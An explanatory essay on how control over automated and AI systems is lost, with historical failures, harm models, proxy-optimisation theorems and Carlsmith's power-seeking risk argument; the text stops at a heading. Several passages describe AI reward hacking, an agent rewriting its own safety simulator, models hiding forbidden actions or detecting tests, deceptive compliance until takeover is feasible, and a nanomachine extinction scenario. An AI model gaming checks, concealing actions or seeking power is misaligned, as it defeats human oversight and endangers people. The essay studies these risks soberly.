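The early-warning alarm of 26 September 1983 could have done far more harm. Soviet satellites watched American missile fields for the heat of a launch. That night the system indicated that one missile was on its way, then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he reported a false alarm. He later told *The Washington Post* that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. Ground radar detected nothing. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently registered as rocket flames.

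Nobody was hurt, and the fault was a simple misclassification. If the same sensors and software had been looking for forest fires, the mistake would have sent a fire crew out for nothing. It mattered because the warning went to a military command that was expecting an attack and had several thousand nuclear warheads. The stakes came almost entirely from what the software was connected to, not from its abilities.

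Accounts differ on how close the alarm came to causing a war. In 2006 the Russian mission to the United Nations said that no single person could have started or prevented one, because a decision to launch would have needed confirmation from several systems. If that is right, Petrov was one of several barriers, which is reassuring about 1983, but the danger would have been much greater if someone had removed the others to save time.

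| Case | Who was affected | Time until correction | What ended it | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting green lights | Users of one junction | About half a second to flashing; repair takes longer | Conflict monitor, then a technician | Malfunction |
| Waymo cars, 2025 | Road users and emergency crews in San Francisco | Into the next day | Suspension of the service, retrieval by hand | Incapability |
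| US ground stop, 2026 | Passengers on thousands of flights | Nearly five hours, then days of delays | Halt to departures while technicians worked | Malfunction |
| Health-care algorithm | Black patients with serious illnesses | Years | Outside study, new target for prediction | Alignment failure |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Investors | Minutes | Five-second pause, cancelled trades | Partly alignment failure, partly misuse |
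| Boeing 737 MAX | 346 people killed | Over four months to grounding | Regulators, then new software | Malfunction and poor design |
| Early-warning alarm, 1983 | Nobody, but potentially many millions | Minutes | Officer's judgement, ground radar | Malfunction |

The health-care algorithm took the longest to correct, although changing a prediction target is not especially hard. A router that floods a network gets attention within half an hour, but software that performs the wrong task well can look successful to its operators.

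### How people lose control of an automated system

Safety engineers have a method, developed by Nancy Leveson, for finding such weaknesses before an accident. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies it to systems that contain AI. The method treats safety as keeping a system within set limits, so loss of control means that the system has gone outside them. This definition is broader than the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and covers a traffic jam as well as a runaway AI.

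The simplest version has four parts. A controller, here a person or a team, gives commands. An actuator carries them out, a sensor sends back measurements, and the controlled process is whatever the controller is trying to keep within limits. The controller also has a process model, a picture of how the process works and will respond. Things go wrong when the controller fails to give a necessary command, gives a harmful one, gives a command at the wrong time, or keeps one up for the wrong length of time.

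Barrett and colleagues go through the parts and ask how AI could cause each kind of error. Many of the factors they list concern the rules people work by. The limits may be missing or out of date, or people may relax them after a quiet period that was just luck. The people in charge may know they should switch a system off but be unwilling to, because a business or a public service has come to depend on it. They may also be too slow. A person who needs a minute to react can't correct a process that does its damage in seconds, so they have to predict it instead.

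The controller may also have a mistaken picture of the process. It may believe that the AI is optimising one thing when the AI's reward specifies another, and tests may not reveal the difference. It may over- or underestimate what the AI can do, or fail to notice that conditions have changed since the AI was trained. Sensors may also send late or false reports, and commands may never reach the actuators.

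The scheme fits the cases above fairly well. The hospital misunderstood what its software was predicting. In 1983 the sensor was at fault. During the flash crash people reacted too slowly, and an automatic pause acted in their place. In San Francisco the commands came late, both from the remote operators to the cars and from the city to the company. Barrett and colleagues also stress that an accident can happen while every component works properly, as happened with the selling program and its high-speed buyers.

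Leveson also argues that controls decay. Organisations grow complacent, the system changes, and weaknesses build up until an ordinary event exposes several of them at once. Fixing only the immediate cause is then a mistake. After the ground stop, the FAA disabled a function on about 60 similar routers, and L3Harris asked the manufacturer to change its software. Both steps make sense, but they address only the router. The failed attempt on 21 October, three weeks before the ground stop, was a warning that a stricter procedure for network changes might have caught.

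The analysis is a checklist and doesn't estimate how often any of these things happen. It covers only people supervising a system in operation, not AI acting as the controller or interactions between several AI systems. The worked example, in which an intelligence agency uses AI to scan chats for bomb threats, is hypothetical. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether the method would work for AGI.

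### Can limited harms add up to an existential one?

All the failures so far ended, and the societies around them carried on. In *Two types of AI existential risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) argues that this may not always be the case. She contrasts decisive risk, in which a very powerful AI directly causes a catastrophe, with accumulative risk, in which no single system needs to be that powerful.

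The accumulative argument starts from harms that already exist on a small scale: manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. These harms interact. For instance, people who no longer trust what they read are harder to warn about a cyberattack, and a government dealing with mass unemployment has less money and attention for repairing its power grid. Society gradually becomes less able to absorb shocks, but at no point is it obvious that something must be done. Then a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a permanent collapse.

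One step in this argument, in which a failure obstructs its own repair, happened on a very small scale in San Francisco. The fire cut the power, the outage stopped the cars, and for a short time the stopped cars blocked firefighters on their way to the fire.

The number of harms matters less than whether they weaken the institutions that correct them. As a toy model, suppose AI harms reduce a society's resilience by three points a year, and the society can restore up to four. The damage never accumulates. But if the harms also weaken courts, newspapers and public agencies, so that the society can restore only two points a year, resilience falls by one point a year and eventually runs out.

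A sceptic can accept every harm on Kasirzadeh's list and still doubt that they add up to an existential catastrophe, which has to be permanent. Societies have recovered from far worse than anything described here. Europe lost perhaps a third or more of its people to the Black Death and recovered. Germany and Japan were functioning democracies within a few years of being devastated by bombing. People also respond to harm while it is building up. San Francisco's supervisors summoned Waymo to a hearing, and a California law now requires operators of driverless cars to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds. On this view, accumulated AI harms could make the world much worse for a long time, but nobody has shown that the damage would be permanent.

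The objection is strong against the claim that the harm would be permanent, but weaker against the other claims. Past recoveries are somewhat reassuring, but they happened in societies that had not handed much of their administration to software, and the health-care algorithm shows that a harm can spread widely for years without anyone responding. Still, none of the cases here damaged people's ability to correct the harm for longer than about a day. The evidence supports treating accumulated harm as a serious social problem, but irreversible collapse is so far only a scenario.

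### What usually keeps the damage small

A signal controller can only change traffic lights, so it could not, for example, take money from a bank account. Its designers can therefore list the dangerous combinations of lights in advance and build a monitor to detect them. That approach would be hopeless for a system that can write and run its own programs.

Most of the systems also had a safe state to fall back on. A junction can flash red, a market can close for five seconds, and an aircraft at the gate can stay there. But an aircraft in the air can't stop, so the 737 MAX's flight-control software had to work correctly the first time. Stopping was safe for one Waymo car, but not when hundreds stopped on the same streets.

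Independent evidence ended several of these failures or would have prevented them. Sunlit clouds caused false readings in the satellites but not in the ground radar. A second sensor would have exposed the false reading on the 737 MAX. Obermeyer and colleagues had medical records that did not depend on billing. When such evidence exists but nobody checks it, as with the hospital software, a failure in one narrow task can still affect a very large number of people.

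Finally, none of these systems acted to prevent its own correction. Barrett and colleagues' list includes an AI that obeys a shutdown command only when obeying suits its goals, but none of the cases above is an example. Waymo's cars pulled over when the company told them to, though some had to be towed. The hospital software did not adjust its scores when researchers began to examine them. A signal controller has no information about the conflict monitor and no way to disconnect it.

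## Why does the harm grow as systems become more general?

A rough way to estimate the harm from a failure is to multiply how much the system reaches, how severe the harm is per hour, and how many hours pass before somebody corrects it:

harm = reach × severity per hour × correction time

This is only an illustration, but it helps to explain why generality matters, because a more general system can increase all three terms.

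### The cost of a bad signal

Suppose that 2,000 vehicles an hour pass through a junction and a faulty controller delays each of them by a minute. The fault causes about 33 vehicle-hours of delay for every hour it lasts. If engineers fix it after six hours, the total is 200 vehicle-hours. If a thousand such junctions share the controller, the same fault causes 200,000 vehicle-hours of delay over the same six hours.

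Something close to this happened in Montgomery County, Maryland. The county's signal system grew from 10 intersections in 1980 to about 780, according to its *ATMS Control*. The system's computer crashed just before midnight on 3 November 2009, and the Washington Examiner's *Montgomery traffic light meltdown highlights age of system* reports that crews did not reconnect every light until 11 p.m. on 5 November, four rush hours later. If 750 signals had stayed faulty through all four, at two hours each and with the invented delays above, the total delay would again have been 200,000 vehicle-hours.

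Drivers noticed this ordinary malfunction immediately, but noticing a fault is only the first step in correcting it. The Federal Highway Administration's *Arterial Management Program* describes monitoring that alerts maintenance staff within five minutes of detecting a failure. IEEE Spectrum's *Independent Computer Problems Snarl Commuter Travel In Washington, DC Area* reports that engineers in Montgomery County still did not know what was wrong at 11 p.m. on 4 November.

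### Copies that fail together

A general model can affect far more than a county's traffic lights, because banks, hospitals and software companies can all use the same model at once. Researchers call this reliance on a shared model "algorithmic monoculture". *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) gives the example of loan applications. If one bank wrongly refuses someone a loan, they can usually try another, but this helps much less if the banks' models make the same mistakes.

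*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* measured how much independent judgement several copies of a model provide. In this 2026 study, AI agents answered 50 yes-or-no forecasting questions, and the researchers checked whether the agents were wrong on the same ones. The correlation between the errors of two copies of a model was 0.68. A standard formula converts a correlation *ρ* among *n* forecasters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

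*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

For ten copies, this gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using different models helped only somewhat, because their errors still had a correlation of 0.40, which made ten of them equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

The same problem affects people who use one model to check another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Nogueira and colleagues combined five programs from different models by majority vote. Voting improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. The overlap in errors may also grow with capability. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap among larger models, and among models from the same company.

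Correlated failures can be harder to manage than independent ones, even when the average number of failures is the same. If each of a thousand separate controllers has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, about ten fail every day. If all thousand run identical software that fails on 1% of days, they all fail together on those days and none fail on the rest. The average is ten a day either way, but a city can send crews to ten junctions and direct traffic round them, but not to a thousand. However, a shared system can be quicker to fix once somebody has found the fault, because a single software update may repair every copy.

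### More actions and less supervision

Generality also changes what can go wrong. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent can reduce outages by loosening the thresholds, and it can rewrite the simulator so that the code still passes. Both measures then look excellent while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An agent that took random actions would be much safer, because it would struggle to get a single code change accepted.

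The designers could forbid changes to the simulator once they had thought of that possibility. But unlike the makers of a junction's conflict monitor, they can't list every dangerous action in advance.

A more capable system can do greater harm when it acts badly, and it may also get less supervision. Its methods are often harder for an ordinary user to follow, and because it usually works well, people tend to check it less. Anthropic's April 2026 system card, a report on the testing of Claude Mythos Preview, called the model the company's best aligned so far and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The company compared it to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients up more dangerous mountains.

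As a hypothetical example, suppose a new model misbehaves a tenth as often per task as the old one, but people give it twenty times as many tasks and each failure does three times as much harm. Expected harm is 0.1 × 20 × 3 = 6 times as great, even though the new model is much better behaved.

### Where the multiplication breaks down

In the formula, damage accumulates at a steady rate, but sometimes the rate itself rises until somebody intervenes. If a fault does one unit of damage in its first hour and the hourly damage doubles after that, the total after six hours is 63 units, not six. Stopping the fault after three hours would limit the total to seven.

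The terms also affect one another. Greater reach can lengthen the correction time, as in the San Francisco blackout, when Waymo's remote operators could not answer a whole fleet's requests at once. Greater severity may shorten it, because people notice serious failures sooner. A system that acted to prevent its own correction would also help determine the correction time.

Some harm is irreversible. If a signal fault kills a pedestrian, repairing the signal ten seconds later doesn't help that person. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't make people forget a secret that an AI agent has published. Anthropic urged customers not to use Mythos Preview where reckless actions could do harm that is hard to reverse. The formula is useless for human extinction, because nobody would be left to correct anything.

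### What happens to the things a goal omits

The power-grid agent's reward omitted the safety margin, which people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, any such omission eventually leads to a loss, however sensible the rest of the goal is.

Their model describes the world by *L* attributes that a person cares about. The person's utility *U*, which measures how good a state of the world is for them, rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest level it can reach. The AI system, which they call the robot, receives a proxy for *U* that depends on only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is less than *L*. The robot changes the world gradually and eventually raises the proxy as high as possible.

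Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a recommender with four attributes. Utility is the sum of the attributes, and a cap of 100 on the sum of their squares represents users' limited attention. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, leaving out content diversity and community well-being. The table uses this example with invented starting values and a floor of zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Content diversity | Community well-being | Proxy | Utility |
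|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best for people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Best for the proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first, because revenue and engagement start out low. After the middle row, the proxy keeps rising but people lose more than they gain, and they finish worse off than they began. Somebody who checked the system only early on would conclude that the proxy worked.

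The loss in the table is limited because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. The theorem also covers cases where attributes can fall further. For any level of utility *u*, however bad, if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising the proxy will eventually take utility down to *u* or below, whichever attributes the designers included. People's welfare can become arbitrarily low in this sense.

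The guarantee holds exactly when, for every *u*, the feasible states with utility of at least *u* form a compact set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or has utility below *u*.

The proof starts with the state that has the highest proxy score among all feasible states with utility of at least *u*. Compactness ensures that such a state exists. Slightly reducing an omitted attribute and spending the freed resources on a rewarded one raises the proxy score, because the proxy doesn't include the omitted attribute. The new state must therefore have utility below *u*, since it scores higher than every state with utility of at least *u*. A robot that keeps improving the proxy will end up in states with utility below *u*.

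The condition fails if people can always exchange a unit of main-road speed for a unit of side-street access and value the two equally, however little they have of either. Endless exchanges would then leave them no worse off. The theorem applies when each further exchange is a worse deal than the last, for example because people care less about extra speed as traffic gets faster.

A signal controller can do only limited damage in this model, because it affects few attributes and can do little more harm to a side street than closing it. A general system might affect many more of the things people value, including their lives. But the theorem also assumes that the robot optimises one fixed goal indefinitely, which is a strong assumption for an AI agent that finishes a task and then stops.

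Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes to the model help:

- **Leaving everything else alone.** If the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its starting level, and the proxy values the others as people do, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. The difficulty is that the robot must avoid affecting a long list of things that nobody has written down.
- **Updating the goal.** A person regularly gives the robot a new proxy that covers the attributes where extra resources would currently do most good. In the table, those are revenue and engagement at the start. At the middle row all four matter equally, so the person stops the robot.

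Updating works only if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react, and leaves people free to change its goal. If the robot could destroy omitted attributes for almost no gain, the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Combining both remedies, with a suitable choice of attributes at each update, leads to the best possible state but requires both sets of assumptions.

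### How much would a safe goal have to specify?

Marklund and colleagues extend this work by asking how much information about people's wishes a goal needs to contain. They compare two robots that have no such information. An untrained robot that acts at random falls over and leaves the world much as it was. A superintelligent robot that pursues a randomly chosen goal may rearrange the world completely, and people would want very few of the possible arrangements. Marklund and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between these two results.

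One proof shows that a goal for a highly capable agent can avoid catastrophe, on average, only if it contains at least *D*/*p* bits of information about what people want. Here *D* is how far the threshold for avoiding catastrophe is above the value of pursuing a random goal, and *p* is the chance that a capable agent could achieve the most achievable outcome if it tried. When *p* is low, the goal has to rank many alternatives correctly, in case the best ones turn out to be impossible.

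With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.001 for random goals and *p* at one in a million, the minimum is only about four million bits, or half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far greater, because describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and the goal might have to cover billions of outcomes. The theorem is therefore alarming only if acceptable outcomes are extraordinarily rare or hard to achieve, and nobody has measured whether they are.

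The main version also assumes that the value of one outcome can't be inferred from the value of any other. But someone who knows that one blackout is bad can guess that the next will be too. Marklund and colleagues prove a similar result for groups of outcomes with the same value, and argue that the requirement would still be impractically large. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work.

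They also prove that, under mild conditions, a goal with very little information can still improve on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are limited by the right amount. The penalty that kept simulated cars from parking on the ramp is a limit of this kind. However, a limited agent may also be unable to do the most valuable things.

### Does capability make alignment easier or harder?

Both theorems keep the goal fixed while capability grows, but developers also improve the goals and the training. Dung argued in 2023 that greater capability would reduce some risks of misalignment and increase others, and that AGI would bring some new ones. We can now check parts of this argument against three years of experience.

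Dung's first reason for optimism was that misaligned systems are less useful, so people have less reason to deploy them. This has been a weak safeguard so far, because a model can be misaligned on rare occasions and extremely useful the rest of the time. Anthropic knew that Mythos Preview could still act recklessly, but judged its potential, especially for defending computer systems, great enough to share it with selected customers.

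Dung also expected capable systems to generalise better from human feedback, and this prediction has held up better. In Anthropic's tests, attempts at misuse succeeded less than half as often with Mythos Preview as with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and behaviour related to deception also fell by more than half. But when Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it did slightly worse than Mythos Preview on alignment.

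Dung predicted that misalignment would become harder to detect. For example, supervisors who can't fully judge an AI's scientific papers may not be able to tell whether it is advancing knowledge or inventing results. Later evidence supports this worry, though for more ordinary reasons. Anthropic ran 24 hours of alignment tests before allowing its staff to use Mythos Preview as an agent, but still didn't know how much risk the early versions posed. Its automated tests could not properly reproduce long sessions on networked computers, where the worst behaviour occurred. Researchers who examined the model's internal activity also found signs in about 29% of test transcripts that it was considering whether it was being tested. That makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring, but it also shows that detection methods have improved.

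The evidence on reward hacking is more mixed. Dung expected more capable systems to find more ways to exploit a faulty reward, as the larger networks did in the traffic simulation. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that the company found and fixed many flaws in its training tasks before using them but missed others, and that some reward hacking of a kind it had seen before still occurred in training. So the problem has persisted, but these reports don't establish that it is getting worse.

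Even when failures become more serious, they may come from random errors rather than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and separated its consistent errors from its random ones. They call a model incoherent if it chooses a different wrong answer each time instead of repeating the same one. On science questions, programming tasks and safety tests, random errors made up a larger share of the total when models reasoned or acted for longer. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but about as coherent or less so on the hardest ones.

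Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like a machine carrying out a plan. The frontier models they tested date from 2025, so newer ones may differ. Their result is compatible with the evidence that copies of a model fail together, since copies can all get the same hard question wrong while giving different answers. Accidents can also be large, as the 737 MAX crashes showed.

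Dung argued that an AGI might be able to prevent people from changing its goals or switching it off, which could make misalignment permanent. It might also understand its own situation well enough to behave well until it could resist successfully. Models that consider whether they are being tested already have part of that understanding.

Anthropic's reports describe no successful, lasting resistance. Early versions of Mythos Preview occasionally hid forbidden actions, but the company concluded that they were trying to finish their assigned tasks and had no hidden goals. It rated the overall risk as very low, though higher than for its previous models. It reasoned in part that earlier models were too poor at concealment to hide dangerous goals through months of heavy use. Anthropic gave that record less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in capability was larger than between previous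 releases.

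## How could a misaligned general system threaten humanity's survival?

The best-known argument for existential risk from AI concerns systems that, unlike a faulty router, would try to stop people from correcting them. In outline, the argument is that people build AI systems that plan better than humans do, some of these systems have the wrong goals, and power over people is useful for almost any goal. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the argument into six premises and assigns a probability to each. Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking AI systems with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

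### Different goals, similar means

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. The thesis is a reason to doubt some people's hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and act on it. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Greater intelligence would make it better at losing, but it would not start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, even if it learned what people mean by "good".

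The orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible. It shows that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee good goals, not that an AI system will have bad ones. Intelligence and good goals might still tend to go together in the systems people actually build, a point Carlsmith credits to the philosopher David Chalmers.

Instrumental convergence explains why a bad goal could be so dangerous. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008, and Bostrom in *Superintelligence*, that systems with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. Suppose a general system manages a city's traffic, and its goal is the highest possible average speed. All five of the intermediate goals on Bostrom's list would help:

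- staying switched on, because speeds may fall if somebody replaces it
- keeping its goal, because engineers who changed the goal to short journeys would get lower speeds
- improving its own abilities, so that it can forecast and plan better
- developing technology, such as better sensors
- gaining resources, such as computers, money and control of more roads

None of this requires a fear of death or a love of power. The same list would apply, for different reasons, if the goal were to prove theorems.

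An ordinary signal controller can optimize for the same average speed without any of these intermediate goals, because it receives only vehicle counts and can't plan around the technician who could switch it off. Carlsmith imagines a similar case, an AI that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, supplies only town A when it should also supply town B. This could be very harmful to town B, but it would not threaten humanity unless the system also tried to gain power, for example by hacking into more computers or resisting attempts to take away its control of the grid.

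The argument therefore covers only systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. And that model is good enough to represent what would happen if they gained or lost power over people, which Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. AlphaGo makes plans but lacks this third property, because it models only a Go board.

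A simple form of resource-gathering has appeared in a game. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players at hide and seek, rewarding the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them. Neither team was rewarded for using the game's boxes and ramps, but both learned to, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could reach them. The example is suggestive, but the experiment seems to have been designed to see whether the players would learn to use tools, and nobody was trying to discourage them from taking objects.

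Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as a claim about how most such systems would behave, not as a logical truth. Training might produce a system that pursues the wrong goal but never considers seizing power. He calls this a delicate balance, since the system would have to keep overlooking a useful option it was able to see. To the objection that most people don't spend their lives pursuing power, he replies that most people won't try to found a billion-dollar company but would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Some researchers have tried to prove versions of the thesis mathematically. *What power seeking theorems do not show*, by the philosopher Thorstad, challenges several of these proofs.

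### Why a dangerous system might behave well

If a system tried to seize power during testing, its developers would presumably retrain it or switch it off. A system that could foresee this would have a reason to behave well until testing ended. To do so, it would need situational awareness, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) describes as a system knowing that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. A traffic signal controller lacks this awareness, so it will behave the same way in testing and in use if the test traffic resembles real traffic.

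A misaligned system may keep doing its job after testing ends, until its chance of seizing control is high enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it can expect 100 units of whatever it is pursuing if it keeps doing its job, 1,000 if it seizes control, and none if it tries and fails. Trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 10%. At 1%, the system does its job, and its record looks the same as that of a system that would never try. If the chance rises to 11%, it tries to seize control, although its goal has not changed.

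Better abilities, wider access or more copies could raise the chance of success, and Carlsmith suggests that disorder caused by other AI systems could too. Close monitoring would lower that chance. The calculation also assumes that the system's goal extends far into the future, because a system whose only goal is to finish its current task gains nothing by waiting. Carlsmith calls deception of this kind "a fairly specific behavior" and expects people to be watching for it.

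### Six premises and a probability

Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and chose 2070 as his deadline because he and many of his readers could expect to live until then. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them gives the chance that all six are true. "Capable planners" are systems with the three properties above.

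| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product | Running product if the first two are certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build capable planners | 65% | 65% | 100% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 100% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 40% |
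| 4. Some of those in use do seek power this way, and together cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% | 26% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 10.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 9.9% |

The third premise is the most complicated. Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any possible situation. But a system needs to behave well only in the situations it actually meets, and people can restrict those situations, limit what the system can do and watch it closely. He thought this might be fairly easy.

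He gave the fourth premise a higher probability because it assumes the third is true. If dangerous systems are much easier to build than safe ones and still look attractive, at least one of many competing developers will probably use them. The main reason for doubt is that smaller accidents would give people warning.

The damage has to grow enormously between the fourth premise and the fifth. A trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would be terrible but would fall far short of ending human control. To end it, a system might steal or earn money, rent computers to run copies of itself, pay or blackmail people, or take over automated factories and weapons. Carlsmith points out that each of these methods has limits. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, experiments take time, and the defenders will have AI too.

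The last two premises concern disempowerment, which people could survive, so the 5% is not an estimate of the chance of extinction. Carlsmith thinks AI systems might kill people to take or keep power, but might also gain much of it peacefully by selling useful services. He gives the sixth premise a 95% probability because he thinks losing control permanently and by accident would very probably ruin humanity's future, whether or not anyone died.

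Carlsmith warned readers not to rely much on the exact figure. He got about 1% using low values for all the premises and about 40% using high ones, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, chose his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later thought should be about 4%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models.

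Events since 2021 have largely settled the first two premises. Companies now compete to build and sell capable agents, though it is still debatable whether these fully meet the definition. Treating both premises as certain and keeping the other four figures the same gives 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%.

The other figures should probably change too, so this is not an up-to-date estimate. When Carlsmith gave the third premise 40%, he noted that 50 years is a long time to learn how to control an AI system's goals. Capable agents arrived within about five years, which makes the premise more worrying. But researchers can now study such agents directly, and none has caused anything like a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power.

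### Does multiplying the steps make the answer too low?

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought 5% was much too low and partly blamed the method. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021), he pointed out that anyone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about every step will give each a probability of around 50%. Multiplying the probabilities then gives 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six, whatever the subject.

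The bias is worse when the steps have a common cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI, and that each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance in a careless world and a 10% chance in a careful one. Someone who estimates each step separately will give it 50% and multiply to get 12.5%. The correct answer is ½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³, or 36.5%. If the first step happens, the world is probably careless, so the chance of the second rises to 82%. If that happens too, the chance of the third rises to 89%.

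Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so in principle they already allow for this, but people may not raise the later probabilities enough. There may also be routes to catastrophe that don't satisfy all six premises, and he added only a percentage point or two for those.

Carlsmith replied, in comments published with Soares's, that some arguments do need many things to happen. For example, multiplying probabilities is the right way to estimate the chance that somebody wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. The skill is in dividing an argument where the real uncertainties lie. He had also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%.

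He had restated the argument in terms of survival, too, and got 95%. Soares was not persuaded by this, because in that version humanity survives if any one of the steps towards disaster fails. One could just as easily list several things that all have to go right. With 50% for having at least 20 years to prepare, 75% for alignment being fairly easy and 60% for a competent research culture, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. (These were not his real estimates.)

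The objection is a sound warning, but it explains little of this disagreement. Soares put his own numbers into both versions and got 77% with three premises and 69% with six. Doubling the number of premises lowered his estimate by eight percentage points, while his estimate is more than 60 points higher than Carlsmith's on either version. Both men may have chosen numbers to fit an answer they already had in mind, but they plainly disagree about the facts.

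### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction

Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky later made their case for a general audience in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025). They argue that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject the conclusion but call the book the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom.

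The argument begins with training, where developers select for behaviour that many different goals could produce. The usual comparison is with evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but produced people who enjoy sweet food and sex, and who then invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. These results would have been hard to predict from the selection process. Similarly, an AI system could end up pursuing something that went along with good scores in training but has little to do with what its developers wanted.

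A very powerful system would then reshape the world to suit that goal. Few goals are achieved efficiently by keeping people alive and free, and people use land, energy and materials that the system could use for something else. They might also try to switch it off or build a rival. The system could therefore have reasons to harm people even if it didn't hate them. MIRI, quoted in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), says that such a system would wipe out humanity "either directly or as a side-effect of other operations".

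Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to lose any conflict with a superhuman system as surely as the best human players now lose to chess programs. An amateur can't predict a chess program's next move, because if she could, she would be able to play as well as the program. But she can safely predict that it will beat her. By the same reasoning, people can expect a superhuman system to win without knowing how.

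In his comments on Carlsmith, Soares suggested that an AI that understood proteins well enough could design microscopic machines, order the ingredients over the internet and hire people to assemble them without meeting anyone. The machines would spread quietly into every human bloodstream and then kill everyone at once. Carlsmith replied that takeover scenarios are harder to construct without such technologies, for example if the AI has to rely on persuasion, economic success or ordinary weapons. Soares thought that biotechnology, unlimited hacking or undiscovered physical effects would also be enough.

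Developers would also get only one real attempt. They can test their methods on systems too weak to defeat humanity, but the methods then have to work the first time on a system that is strong enough, because nobody would survive to learn from a mistake. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction unless somebody prevents it. They think governments could still do so by stopping the development of such systems.

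In this argument, disempowerment and extinction nearly coincide, because a system that needs the planet for something else has no reason to leave people on it. Carlsmith's premises, by contrast, allow for people surviving for centuries under systems they can't control. A review in Lawfare says the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what would happen before the first superhuman system existed.

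The last question matters because people might learn from smaller disasters. Soares doubted that they would. He called Covid-19 a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics and predicted that governments would still not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith replied that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did far less damage but helped turn several countries against nuclear power. If an AI killed 50 million people and then lost, he expected research bans and perhaps threats to bomb data centres. Soares agreed that such a disaster might be enough, but thought it unlikely because few systems would be able to kill 50 million people but not everyone.

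### Five routes to mass death

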